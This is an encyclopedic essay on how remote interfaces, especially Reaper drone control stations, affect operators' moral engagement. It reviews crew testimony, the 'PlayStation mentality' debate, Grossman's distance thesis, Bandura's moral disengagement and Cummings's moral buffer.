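# Moral engagement when acting on the world through screens and remote interfaces

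## What it means to act through a screen and to stay morally engaged

Mediated action is acting on distant things through a device that transmits commands and returns selected information. Surgeons who operate a robotic arm from another room do this, as do pilots of deep-sea robots and crews of armed drones. Some of these people can injure or kill, and since the 2000s philosophers, psychologists and soldiers have argued over how the device affects the user's conscience. Some argue that a screen makes harm easy to overlook and easy to inflict, others that a good camera shows harm so closely that it damages the person watching. Much of the evidence comes from military drone crews, particularly those flying the MQ-9 Reaper.

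### One Reaper strike

In *The Distance Paradox*, a 2018 article on Royal Air Force crews, Peter Lee describes a strike he watched in July 2016. Lee, an ethicist and former air force chaplain, sat behind a British crew in a control station at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The screen showed an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike. The sensor operator guided a Hellfire missile onto the man, holding his breath for the half minute of its flight, then breathed out and said his heart was beating out of his chest.

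A satellite link let the crew do this from another continent. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, a team near the war zone handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission. Each command passes through ground networks, up to a satellite and down to the aircraft, and the video comes back the same way. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (David Thirtyacre, 2022) puts the delay at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds in each direction. So the crew sees the motorbike where it was up to a second ago, and any correction takes about as long again to reach the aircraft. At 50 kilometres an hour, the bike travels 7 to 28 metres during the two delays combined, not counting reaction time.

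The pilot flies the aircraft, selects the weapon and pulls the trigger, while the sensor operator aims the camera and holds a laser on the target to guide the missile. British crews have a third member, a mission intelligence coordinator, who checks that the others are watching the right person. None of them decides alone. James Thompson's *Cleared hot*, an Air Force account, describes the usual sequence. A controller working with the troops on the ground takes the request to their commander, who consults a specialist in collateral damage and a military lawyer, then seeks approval from the first one-star general up the chain of command. This can take minutes or several hours. After launch, the crew can still divert the missile by moving the laser to empty ground. The pilot may also refuse to shoot, as Lee told Brookman-Byrne (2020) in *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies*.

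Accounts differ on how much drone crews can see. Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer, interviewed more than a hundred crew members who had killed by drone. His *Distance in War* (2015) describes a bank of video monitors, several maps and nearly ten separate ways of talking to the outside world. The pilot and sensor operator each watch the video on their own screen until impact. Christine Sixta Rinehart's *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds* (2026) reports that crews can zoom to within roughly ten feet of the strike site. *Drone, Inc*, by the campaign group CorpWatch, describes much less detailed video, in which a person filmed from 10,000 feet shrinks to a splotch. The age of the equipment probably explains part of the disagreement, since CorpWatch mostly describes the cameras on early Predators, the Reaper's smaller predecessor. But CorpWatch also describes a limit that a sharper lens does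 not remove. Zooming in is like looking through a soda straw, so an operator who zooms in enough to read a number plate can no longer see the street around it.

The crew hears only the friendly side. An essay in Lawfare describes crews hearing the emotion in a friendly soldier's voice over the radio, often with the firefight in the background. They see the man on the motorbike on a screen, without sound.

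After a strike, a Reaper usually stays overhead, and its crew has to assess the result. It can circle for hours, whereas a jet often lacks the fuel to linger. One pilot told Lee about watching a dead man's wife and children when the body reached them. Another crew, whose strike on a vehicle carrying explosives had also killed civilians, watched for hours as people on the ground removed the bodies. One crew member's drive home after a shift took thirty-eight minutes, and someone would hand him a baby when he got there. Mitch Duque's *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* summarises a 2023 review of this work and uses the phrase "psychological whiplash" for the jump from watching to striking to assessing within minutes.

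### The loop, and where it leaks

Operating a Reaper drone involves a loop of six stages that applies equally well to a surgical robot or a warehouse machine. Information about harm can be lost at every stage.

| Stage | In a Reaper strike | How information about harm drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Cameras film the scene | Roofs, darkness and a narrow view hide people; nobody hears them |
| Display | The video crosses the satellite link to a monitor | A limited link coarsens the picture, and it arrives late |
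| Decide | Crew, lawyers and commanders judge what they see | People overlook what they are not looking for |
| Command | Trigger and laser inputs travel to the aircraft | The trigger feels the same whoever is at the other end |
| Effect | The missile lands | The scene may have changed during the flight |
| Feedback | The camera shows the aftermath | The aircraft leaves, or smoke and rubble cover the dead |

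Thirtyacre uses a shorter loop, which the fighter pilot John Boyd devised for air combat: observe, orient, decide, act. Transmission delay lengthens the observing and acting steps. Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with varying delays, and scored their final position from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). In the fast fights, a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds lowered their scores by about 0.4 points. This loss of skill is not direct evidence about conscience, though an operator who cannot correct an action in time also cannot change it to spare someone.

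Not every loss reflects on the operator. A loss at the sensing stage comes from the limits of the equipment, which cannot show a child who is indoors, however concerned the operator is. A loss at the deciding stage can reflect on the operator, because the child is on the screen and the people watching miss her or discount her. Arguments about what screens do to character are about the deciding stage, and using cases of bad video to settle them causes a good deal of confusion.

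### The parts of moral engagement

A person is morally engaged when they notice that an act harms someone, believe the harm is real, feel responsible for it, and let it count in deciding whether to restrain themselves. Any one of these four parts can fail while the others hold, though they usually occur together and are easy to mistake for a single thing.

A U.S. strike team failed to notice children near its target in Kabul on 29 August 2021. According to the official account from General Kenneth McKenzie of U.S. Central Command (2021), as many as six Reaper drones watched a compound linked to Islamic State's Afghan branch, and the team then followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours. To protect bystanders, the team waited until the car had stopped and set the missile to explode inside it. The missile killed as many as ten civilians, up to seven of them children, and McKenzie conceded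 that the car had probably posed no threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that the Air Force general who reviewed the strike later confirmed that children were in view two minutes before launch. Nine seconds before launch, four adults and two children were visible. He called the children "100 percent not obvious". The team had spent the day looking for a bomber, and in the NZ Herald report the general said that a viewer had to be looking for the children to see them.

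This account comes from the institution that fired the missile, and its leaders had defended the strike for more than two weeks. But if the account is roughly right, the people involved knew that lives were at stake, treated the decision as their own and tried to limit the harm, but did not see who was there.

A failure of belief alone is harder to find among drone crews, judging by their own reports. Every one of Campo's interviewees rejected the comparison with a video game, so I use an invented case. Suppose a trainee is working in a simulator, and the instructors switch the feed to a live aircraft without telling him. He sees the figures fall and knows that he pulled the trigger. He would never do this to real people, but he believes the figures are simulated.

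A sensor operator might see the man on the motorbike clearly, have no doubt that he exists and be willing to steer the missile away if a child appeared, yet not feel responsible for his death. If asked who killed him, she might name the general who approved the strike and the pilot who pulled the trigger, since so many people were involved. People can also feel responsible for deaths they did not cause. Lee (2019), in *The Distance Paradox*, a set of slides that shares its title with the article, quotes a British intelligence coordinator who was watching over an American Marine when an explosion killed him. The coordinator asked himself what he had missed and what he could have done to stop it.

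Restraint fails when an operator recognises a child, knows she is real, accepts that he will be responsible for her death, and fires anyway because he is afraid to contradict the officer on the line. By contrast, twenty-two of Campo's interviewees described receiving an order to strike that "did not feel right", then stalling, looking again and arguing for something else. All twenty-two believed they had prevented unintended casualties, though that is their own estimate of what would have happened.

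A soldier can weigh a death honestly, think it justified, and fire without lacking restraint. Restraint depends on whether the harm could have changed the decision. The best evidence for that is what the operator does when the justification disappears, for instance when a bystander walks into the frame after the missile has been launched.

### Why distress is a poor guide

None of the four parts is distress. The crews' testimony supports neither half of the common belief that distress is a sign of a working conscience and its absence a sign of a broken one.

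One very experienced crew member told Lee that he was "absolutely cold" when he struck a human target and that his heart rate barely moved. He also said that he followed the rules of engagement. If both statements are true, he was attentive without being distressed. This is plausible, because checking whether anyone else is near the target takes concentration, and a pounding heart may not help. Lee could not tell whether the man had always been like this or had changed over years of the work.

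Zara, a sensor operator quoted in Lee's slides, had the opposite experience. Her crew had hit a group of fighters and was tracking a survivor who had realised he was being followed, and she watched him being sick with fear. Then the crew got clearance and killed him. She said that the strike would stay with her forever. The man's terror moved her but did not stop her, because she also thought that what his side was doing was horrendous. Distress is one factor in a decision, and orders or the safety of friendly troops can outweigh it. Sometimes it comes too late to affect the decision. Another sensor operator found a clean kill easier than going back to examine wounded men for the damage report, knowing that "We did that to them, and they're suffering now".

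Lasting distress falls under two headings, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and moral injury. PTSD is diagnosed when exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence is followed by intrusive memories, avoidance, low mood and high arousal. Exposure through a screen can qualify if it is part of the person's job. Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. In *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on police, paramedics and firefighters, Lentz, Smith-MacDonald and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two by mechanism. PTSD involves threat and fear, while moral injury does not require fear. The same person can have both. Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of moral injury.

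The distinction matters for people who kill remotely from Nevada, since nothing on the screen can hurt them physically. It also affects what we can infer from their symptoms. A man can have nightmares about a beheading he could not have prevented and feel no guilt. Guilt over his own strike is more informative, because to feel it he must have noticed the harm, believed it was real and connected it with himself. But it comes after the act, so it is weak evidence that he will hold back next time. Sixta Rinehart, following the ethicist Adam Henschke, counts growing numb to killing as a second kind of moral injury. Numbness is better given a separate name, since someone who has gone numb may feel no guilt to report.

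### Four kinds of distance

These debates use "distance" to mean several things without separating them. Psychological distance is how far something seems from the self, and psychologists count four kinds: space, time, social relation (a stranger is further away than a friend) and likelihood (a possible injury is further away than a certain one). The idea is part of construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about psychologically distant things. Lee quotes a wartime example that fits the theory, though one quotation proves nothing. The bomber pilot Leonard Cheshire, who had seen Cologne in flames from above, wrote that the morale of the German citizen was burning with it.

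A Reaper crew is thousands of miles from its target in space and about a second away in time. Socially, the target is at first a foreigner and an enemy, but the crew may then spend weeks watching him eat, drive to the mosque and play with his children. As for likelihood, the crew can be certain that the man exists but quite unsure that the intelligence has identified him correctly. Lee's "distance paradox" is that crews moved further from their targets physically while coming closer visually and emotionally. This looks less like a paradox once the four kinds of distance are separated, because distance in space can grow without the others growing too.

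### The case of an uploaded mind

An uploaded mind, or whole brain emulation, would be a working copy of a human mind running on a computer. Nobody has made one. It would be an extreme case for the question of moral engagement, because it could see a physical street only through a camera and move a physical object only through a machine. A drone operator can take off the headset, drive home and pick up his child, and he knows what an injury is because he has a body that can be injured. If his concern for the people on the screen survives, his ordinary life away from the screen may be what sustains it. A faithful copy would remember ordinary life but could add to those memories of the physical world only through a device, and it might spend its days in a simulated place that felt more immediate than any video feed. Eyes and nerves are also channels with delays and omissions, so the upload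 may differ from everyone else only in degree. Still, a person who doubts a video feed can sometimes go and look, while the upload could only switch to another feed.

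## The view that remote control makes harming people easier

The best-known statement of this view is one sentence in a legal study. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Alston, 2010) set out for the UN Human Rights Council when a state may lawfully kill a person it has singled out. Philip Alston, a law professor, was the Special Rapporteur at the time. Because drone operators work so far away and only through screens and an audio feed, he saw "a risk of developing a 'Playstation' mentality to killing", meaning that they might come to treat it like a video game. He cited no studies of operators or interviews with them. He went on to say that states should train operators who have never been in battle to respect the laws of war. The chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reprints the passage. Reuters'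 *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010) also presented this as a risk, writing that such killings "could lead to" the mentality.

Alston had been blunter that February in *A killer above the law*, a Guardian article he wrote with the human rights lawyer Hina Shamsi. They described a PlayStation mentality that already "surrounds drone killings", with young soldiers "raised on a diet of video games" killing real people by joystick. They then asked five questions, one of which was how this generation of soldiers would value the right to life. The others were about commanders and standards, including whether killing would become more attractive than capture and whether the number of "acceptable" civilian deaths would rise.

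*Convenient Killing* (Cole, Dobbing and Hailwood, 2010), a briefing for the pacifist organisation Fellowship of Reconciliation, opens with that passage. (It dates the article to August, but the web address in its footnote gives 8 February, so Alston moved from the stronger wording to the weaker one.) The briefing calls the PlayStation mentality perhaps the core concern about armed drones. It argues that distance lowers the threshold for launching an attack, and that operators, "rather than seeing human beings, perceive mere blips on a screen". It says the resulting "culture of convenient killing" may be reason enough for a ban.

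Their conclusion goes further than their evidence. They worked from published sources and interviewed no operators. The "blips" appear in a warning by Keith Shurtleff, a US Army chaplain and ethics instructor, who feared that soldiers removed from the horrors of war would lose the deterrent those horrors provide. A former CIA officer whom they quote elsewhere, however, remembered "little figures scurrying", then an explosion, then "rubble and charred stuff". The most serious evidence they cite is a US military inquiry into a February 2010 attack on an Afghan convoy that killed 23 civilians. The inquiry found that drone operators had "downplayed" the presence of civilians because they wanted the attack to go ahead. This counts against the operators, but they could not have downplayed the civilians' presence without some sign of it, so the case is a poor example of people seeing only blips.

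Later writers dropped the word "risk". Himal Southasian's *Death by drone* closely follows the wording of *Convenient Killing* but treats the PlayStation mentality as an established fact, saying that human rights activists "correctly dubbed" it that.

### What the argument needs

None of these writers sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to be this:

1. The interface hides the suffering that the operator causes.
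2. People are less inhibited about causing suffering that they cannot see or hear.
3. The operator is in no physical danger.
4. Controls that resemble a game's encourage a player's attitude.
5. So an operator finds it easier to kill than a fighter at the scene would.

If remote interfaces hide suffering, and people are less reluctant to hurt those they cannot see, then remote control makes harming people easier. The argument needs both premises. It fails if the camera shows the wounded clearly, or if people are just as reluctant to hurt someone out of sight.

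The claim about games is the weakest of the four, and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Neither Alston nor Cole and colleagues offer evidence that a joystick changes anyone's attitude, and aircraft had joysticks decades before games did.

It is less clear whether the operator's own safety makes harming people easier. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) describes the history of weapons, from stones and bows to missiles, as one of killing from further and further away, which gets around both the fear of being killed and the resistance to killing. But removing fear does not remove conscience, and while a frightened soldier may run away, he may also shoot too early. In a second report, to the United Nations General Assembly in August 2010, Alston himself listed the absence of fear among the possible advantages of military robots. They might use force more conservatively because they have no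 pressing need for self-preservation, and make fewer mistakes because they don't feel fear, tiredness or a desire for revenge. He called these advantages hypothetical. Someone flying a Reaper from Nevada can still get tired or want revenge, but he can wait before firing without risking his life.

In *Further Developing the 'Playstation Mentality'*, Graham Dumas, then a law student, read Alston as predicting that forces which risk little will take fewer precautions. He replied that the same low risk could bring civilians more warnings, because no soldier has to expose himself to deliver them. The operator's safety therefore supports that prediction only if operators use it to shoot sooner instead of looking longer, and nothing in the argument shows that they do.

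The conclusion also doesn't specify what "easier" means or which fighter at the scene is the comparison. Compared with a soldier using a bayonet, almost everyone in a modern army kills from far away, including artillery crews who never see a target. A drone crew has less to fear than a jet pilot but usually has more time to look. "Easier" is worrying only if it means that operators become more willing to kill people they should spare, or less willing to check who their targets are.

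### Grossman's distance thesis

The idea that distance weakens the inhibition against harming people predates drones. Its most influential source is *On Killing* (1995) by Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reproduces his best-known diagram, which ranks ways of killing by distance, from hand-to-hand combat through the knife, bayonet, pistol, grenade and rifle to bombers and artillery. In the diagram, resistance to killing falls steadily as distance grows. The resistance axis is marked only "low" and "high", without numbers, so the curve illustrates a claim rather than plotting measurements. To support the claim, Grossman reports that soldiers have often refused to kill at close quarters and that there are virtually no cases of anyone refusing to fire from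 far away.

Grossman adds that emotional distance, like physical distance, can make harming people easier. A soldier may feel this distance because he sees the enemy as racially or culturally alien, or as morally inferior. The distance can also be mechanical, when he looks at the target through a television screen or a thermal sight. Grossman called this "Nintendo warfare" about fifteen years before Alston's reference to PlayStation.

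Historians dispute some of the data behind Grossman's claim that soldiers resist killing. He relied heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who wrote in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than about a quarter of American riflemen fired at the enemy in a given action. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving field notebooks showed no sign of such a count, and that an officer who had accompanied Marshall did not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Grossman's defenders point to other evidence, such as the low hit rates of massed musket fire, but the exact percentages probably deserve no weight.

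Better figures would still not show why a rifleman did not fire. He may be unwilling to kill, or he may not want to lift his head while someone is shooting at him. Sharkey's two obstacles, fear and reluctance, both shrink as the range grows, so counting the men who did not fire cannot separate their effects. Bomber and artillery crews also work in teams, watched by their comrades, and often cannot see whom they hit. Any of these differences from the lone rifleman could explain why they so rarely refuse. Experiments can separate such causes better than war memoirs can, which is why this debate so often draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies and Abraham Rutchick's more recent work on killing bugs remotely.

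In *Drones, information technology, and distance* (2013), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh uses the idea of moral knowledge to explain why distance should matter. On his view, meeting a vulnerable face and body normally holds a fighter back. Someone fighting through a screen never meets them, so he can know that he is attacking a person without being restrained by that knowledge. This improves on Grossman's diagram in one respect, since distance now matters only because it usually hides the target's face and body. It also makes the argument easier to defeat, because Coeckelbergh himself says that long surveillance can partly give the target a face again, in which case the barrier to killing should partly return.

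### Bandura's eight mechanisms

The psychologist Albert Bandura asked how decent people manage to do harm. His theory, set out in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999), starts from self-censure. People compare their conduct with their standards and hold back from harm because they expect to condemn themselves otherwise. Self-censure works only when something activates it. Moral disengagement is Bandura's term for switching it off selectively while keeping one's standards. He lists eight mechanisms, which change how people see the act, their own part in it, its effects or its victims. *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (Bandura, 2017) applies them to drones and supplies most of the examples below.

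| Mechanism | What it does | Example from drone warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Gives the harm a worthy purpose | The target is an imminent threat to the nation |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the harm an innocent name | Successful strikes are "touchdowns" and "jackpots" |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the harm beside something worse | Other weapons would have killed more civilians |
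| Displacement of responsibility | Passes the act to an authority | Lower officials refer the decision upwards |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads the act over many people | Each person does a small task that looks harmless |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Hides, shrinks or disputes the damage | Supporters play down the number of civilians killed |
| Dehumanisation | Strips the victim of human qualities | A crew regards enemy fighters as less than human |
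| Attribution of blame | Holds the victim or circumstances responsible | "They chose to live next to a bomb-maker" |

The last example is invented, because Bandura gives none for drones.

Only the disregard of consequences depends directly on distance. In the 1999 article, Bandura writes that people harm others more easily when they cannot see the suffering and when the act is remote from its effects in space and time, and he describes the present as an era of "faceless warfare". He also cites a 1970 experiment by Harvey Tilker as showing that even a strong sense of personal responsibility restrains people only weakly if they do not see the harm. If this applies to drone crews, telling an operator "this is your decision" would not make up for a poor video image.

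The other mechanisms also work at close range. One of Bandura's examples is a prison guard who strapped the prisoner's legs to the chair at 126 executions. He told himself that he was not the executioner, called the extra pay "baby-sitting" money, and said that in the end it was "just another job". In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, which did not vary distance, people set the strength of electric shocks (nobody actually received any) for groups whose work was poor. They chose harsher shocks when they shared the decision than when each was personally responsible, and harsher shocks for people they had heard described as animal-like than for people described in humane terms. The shocks were much harsher when the two influences were combined.

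Bandura also writes that moral disengagement is easiest for the intermediaries in a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out and see its results. A Reaper crew does carry out the decision and see the results, so if the theory is right, the people most at risk of disengaging are not the crew but those who compile a target list or pass on an approval. Most of his drone examples are indeed about officials.

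Bandura wrote in 2017 that information on pilots' attitudes was lacking because of secrecy, so he inferred disengagement from their behaviour. He reasoned that because pilots kill at work and then go home to their families, they must switch their morality off and on. This does not follow, since a pilot who thinks a strike is justified can hold the same standards all day. Bandura also reported that video close-ups of dead women and children haunted operators and that "the carnage is visible in gruesome detail", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of faceless warfare.

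Lee (2017), in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, objected that high-definition video engages British drone crews more deeply. Bandura (2017), in *Moral disengagement revisited*, answered that soldiers can be morally engaged in the mission and still disengage while doing the killing it requires. They also disagreed about one sensor operator, who had called Islamic State "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against" because of the group's rapes and executions. Lee considered this a legitimate moral comparison, while Bandura called it a "subhumanisation" of the enemy. Lee's reading is closer to the man's words, which condemn what the fighters did and do not deny that they are human. Bandura's answer is also compatible with almost any testimony, since it can treat a calm operator as successfully disengaged and an anguished one as imperfectly disengaged. To be testable, the theory would have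 to predict conduct, for instance that crews who use more euphemisms, or who see less of the aftermath, will question fewer doubtful strikes.

### Cummings's moral buffer

In a 2006 article, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, describes a "moral buffer", a form of distancing that an interface or an automated recommendation creates. It lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. She distinguishes it from Bandura's moral disengagement, in which people suspend their own self-censure. The buffer is a feature of the tools, and it makes disengagement easier by adding ambiguity about who did what. This distinction matters in practice because designers can change a display more easily than they can change how operators judge their own actions.

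Cummings relies on Grossman and Milgram to attribute part of the buffer to remoteness. Her own contribution is to attribute the other part to automation. People tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence. In one experiment she cites, 39 of 40 participants made errors by following wrong automated advice, although they could have checked it against other gauges that contradicted it. In a follow-up using a flight simulator, participants who knew they would have to justify their strategies and results made fewer such errors. Cummings thinks it likely that people see the computer as another member of the team and can shift responsibility onto it as they do onto colleagues, but she says this needs more research.

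In Cummings's military cases, the crews misjudged the situation. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending towards the ship. It was climbing, but the display did not show the rate of change in altitude, so they had to work it out in their heads or on scratch pads. In Iraq, operators of Patriot missile batteries had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, and the system shot down a British and an American jet, killing three people. Cummings believes that problems of accountability underlay the bad displays, and they may have, but the facts she gives do not show that anyone felt less responsible.

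How far this applies to a Reaper depends on whether the moral buffer comes from automation or from sharing responsibility with other people. Cummings's idea also appears in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*, which deals with highly autonomous weapons that need no constant human supervision. A Reaper crew supervises constantly and steers the missile by hand, so it has little automated advice to blame, but it works with many colleagues. Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, because each person in a group feels less responsible for the result, whereas the approval procedure for a Reaper strike involves many people. More people can also catch more mistakes, and she offers no way to weigh that benefit against the weaker sense of responsibility.

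Alston was less worried about responsibility, writing in his August report that it is generally easy to determine who is responsible when humans operate a weapon by remote control and make the final decision. He was writing about legal responsibility, and an operator who is legally responsible may not feel that he did anything.

### Operators and states

Alston claimed that drones may make operators readier to pull the trigger, and may make governments readier to use force because none of their own people will die. People often cite him for the claim that drones make killing easier without saying which of the two groups they mean. In his May report, he said "the greater concern" was that policymakers and commanders would be tempted to interpret the legal limits on who can be killed too broadly. In his August report, he wrote that robotic forces may make it easier for policymakers to enter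 a war, and that distance may lower the threshold at which drone operators are willing to use force.

Either claim can be true without the other. Even if every crew is scrupulous, checks each target for days and refuses doubtful shots, a president who doesn't risk losing soldiers may approve ten times as many strikes. Crews could also become callous while their government, for diplomatic reasons, orders hardly any strikes. The remedies differ too. Alston wanted better training for operators, but he asked states to keep the same criteria for who counts as a target, whatever the weapon.

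Alston's successors at the UN mostly pursued the claim about states, which doesn't depend on how operators think or feel. Christof Heyns argued in 2013 that a government faces weaker political constraints at home when it loses no soldiers, especially because it can keep the details of drone strikes from the public. According to CPNN's *The growing use of weaponised drones risks destabilising global peace and security*, Agnès Callamard, who held the same post in 2020, warned that year that people could see war "as normal rather than the opposite of peace".

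The psychology of voters could still connect the two claims. The abstract of *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force* asserts that people are more likely to support lethal force the more morally distant they are from the atrocities of war, but leaves open how much moral disengagement affects that support. The argument about hidden suffering would in any case fit voters better than drone crews, because voters see almost nothing of a strike.

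The United States carried out 9 drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2007, 34 in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 53 in 2010 by 23 August, according to figures reproduced by Cole and colleagues. The rise appears to support the claim that drones make states more willing to use force, but the number of drones also grew, and so did the fighting across the border in Afghanistan. Showing that drones had this effect would require knowing how many of those 149 strikes the government would have attempted with piloted aircraft or soldiers if it had not had drones.

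## The opposing views: cameras bring operators close, or orders and loyalties steer their attention

Several people who have worked with drone crews reject the argument that remote control makes killing easier because a screen hides the victim's suffering. In their experience, crews who watch a target on clear video for days or weeks get closer to him than most bomber pilots ever got to theirs, and killing him affects them more as a result. Other critics think both sides pay too much attention to distance. They argue that crews notice what their display, task and employer make prominent, mostly threats and friendly troops, and that seeing anyone else clearly may not help that person much.

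### Lee's distance paradox

Lee presents the "distance paradox" as a break in the history of air warfare. Until the RAF's first Reapers arrived in 2007, airmen saw less of the people they killed as they moved further away from them. In January 1918 the British pilot James McCudden fired on a German two-seater from about 100 yards and saw bits of wood fall off its fuselage. Second World War bombers flew as high as 25,000 feet, too high for their crews to make out people. By 2003 RAF pilots could launch the Storm Shadow cruise missile from more than 500 kilometres away. Lee estimates that a Reaper crew on another continent can see a target about as well as McCudden saw his at 100 yards. The crew also has a better view of what happens next, since McCudden was thousands of feet up when he watched the wreck hit the ground.

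McCudden's memoir also suggests that a close view doesn't guarantee sympathy. A few days later, he shot down another crew and wrote that they "deserved to die" because they had no idea how to defend themselves. He guessed that they had been too lazy to train properly. Lee thinks he may have been justifying the killing to himself. If a pilot who fought at such short range could talk himself out of sympathy, a Reaper crew with an equally good view presumably can too.

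Between July 2016 and February 2018, Lee observed two RAF Reaper squadrons at work and conducted 90 interviews, with 45 serving crew members, 21 former ones and 24 spouses or partners. He changed their names, and the Ministry of Defence's ethics committee approved the research. Lee does not explain in his article how individuals came to take part. Crew members who wanted to answer the PlayStation accusation may have been more eager to talk, and those who had left in distress may have been harder to find.

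A sensor operator whom Lee calls Simmo spent three days canoeing and abseiling with children from his local school. Eighteen hours after he got back, he was at work, "watching a prisoner having his head cut off". Another sensor operator, Jake, once had to choose which of two fighters to kill, because a single missile could not hit both. He asked himself what right he had to decide which of them would live another sixty years and have grandchildren.

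Jake and one other interviewee reached a point where they could no longer kill anyone, even a confirmed enemy fighter in a lawful and authorised strike. This is the clearest sign in Lee's interviews that closeness can hold people back. But it happened to two people out of 66, and Jake later adapted, though he said he hated being able to live with having killed. Lee thinks most crew members have enough empathy to help them do the work but not so much that they have to stop. He does not claim that a good view makes crews unwilling to kill.

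### Distress without restraint

In the 2013 conference paper *Killing in High Definition*, Fitzsimmons and Sangha attribute combat stress among American crews to seeing the people they kill in graphic detail on video and then driving home to their families. By contrast, a pilot who had bombed German cities in the Second World War recalled that he "could not visualize the horrible deaths" he caused. Fitzsimmons and Sangha add that watching a target's ordinary life makes it harder to kill him. They quote an airman whose unit followed a bomb-maker for weeks, while he ate lunch, played football with his two little girls and got up at night to build weapons. The airman said that, whatever anyone thought of the man, "he does have two daughters".

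Fitzsimmons and Sangha took their quotations from newspapers, magazines and books rather than interviewing crews themselves, and many of the people quoted are squadron commanders. Several of the quotations come from a 2008 Associated Press article by Scott Lindlaw about stress among Predator crews. The geographer Derek Gregory notes in *Theory of the drone 9* (2013), on his blog Geographical Imaginations, that none of the five pilots and sensor operators Lindlaw interviewed said the work had particularly troubled them, which Fitzsimmons and Sangha leave out.

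Fitzsimmons and Sangha propose to protect crews by hiding the victims. From the moment of launch, software would cover the people on the operators' screens with simple graphics "designed to dehumanize the victims' appearance", while commanders kept the real picture on a separate monitor. They argue that this would not make killing easier, because crews have already killed thousands of people while seeing them clearly, and because commanders, not crews, decide whom to strike. In their account, seeing the victims affects how crews feel afterwards but not whom they kill.

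The thousands of deaths do not establish this, because they come only from strikes that went ahead, and leave out strikes that a crew delayed or argued against, as some of Campo's interviewees did. The timing of the graphics is also a problem, because they would appear while the missile is in flight and the crew can still divert it. Matt Martin, a Predator pilot who wrote a memoir, once saw two boys on a bicycle ride into the picture seconds before his missile struck. He could not save them, but a crew with a little more time might save a child, provided the software did not draw the child as just another target.

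### What the crew knows about the target

Dave Blair flew three tours in gunships over Iraq before he became a Predator pilot, and Karen House counselled Predator and Reaper crews. *Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House, 2017) draws on their own experience and on conversations with an unstated number of crew members. They accept Grossman's claim that killing is harder at close range, but think the distance that matters is psychological. They call a crew's attachment to the target "cognitive combat intimacy", and say it depends on how clearly the crew sees him and for how long. A Reaper crew sees its target far more clearly and for far longer than an artillery gunner firing at a map square, and Blair and House consider the crew's position closest to a sniper's.

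In *‘We watched his whole life unfold. . .Then you watch the death’*, Huntington and Eckert (2022) also stress duration. They argue that distance protects crews from enemy fire, but that long surveillance before and after the shot exposes them to emotional costs that earlier writers underestimated.

Blair and House write that aiming the missile further connects the operator to the target. A sensor operator has to guess what the target will do, and might think, "If I were him, I would sprint when I hear this missile", then shift the crosshairs. Blair and House call this "hunter's empathy". The operator takes the man's point of view in order to kill him, so understanding what someone is thinking doesn't have to lead to mercy.

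They also retell the story of a pilot, himself a father, who waited for hours until his target, a notorious terrorist facilitator, had walked far enough from his child for a clean shot. The strike killed the man and spared the child. The child then walked back and began to arrange the pieces of his father into the shape of a body. The distressed pilot asked for another crew to take over.

Blair and House noticed that the better crews knew certain targets, the less the strikes disturbed them, which Grossman's model could not explain. They argue that the effect depends on what kind of person the crew gets to know. A "tragic enemy" is someone fighting for understandable reasons, such as a conscript, and killing him becomes more traumatic the closer the crew gets. With a "malicious enemy", such as an Islamic State leader who rapes children, the risk of trauma rises at first, when the crew sees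 only a human being, then falls as the crew learns what he has done.

The worst position is therefore in the middle, where a crew can see that the target is human but doesn't know why it has to kill him. Blair and House want crews to know enough to agree with the order. They also warn that after too many strikes without rest, crews grow used to killing and lose all ability to feel empathy. They write that some crews could no longer remember everyone they had killed. Blair and House drew their curve from experience, without measurements.

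A camera rarely shows that a man has raped or beheaded anyone. The crew usually learns this from a briefing. Blair and House describe how experienced officers "paint the landscape of the fight and describe the characters therein". They intend this to be honest, and crews may well need it. But a crew that wrongly believes a taxi driver is a bomb-maker can agree with the order just as sincerely, and may feel just as little regret until it learns the truth. So even this version of the argument for closeness depends heavily on what the institution tells the crew about the person on the screen.

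### Seeing a person and killing him anyway

In *Drones and Video Games* (2014), Kyle Grayson, who studies popular culture and world politics, accepts that drone crews feel present on the battlefield but doubts that this feeling protects anyone. He thinks critics who speak of a PlayStation mentality misunderstand games as well as war. Players become attached to characters and feel anxiety or grief over what happens to them, so a resemblance to a game would not make a crew detached. He also cites Joanna Bourke's history of killing in twentieth-century wars, which found that soldiers could think of an enemy as a person much like themselves and still kill him.

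Adam Harvey's clothing line, Stealth Wear, relies on a similar idea. Adelman describes it in *The Limits of Recognition* as a range of hoodies, hijabs and burqas made of silver-plated fabric that hides body heat from thermal cameras. The clothes are meant to stop a drone crew from recognising the wearer as human and so as a possible target. If being recognised as human reliably led to mercy, people under drones would want to be visible.

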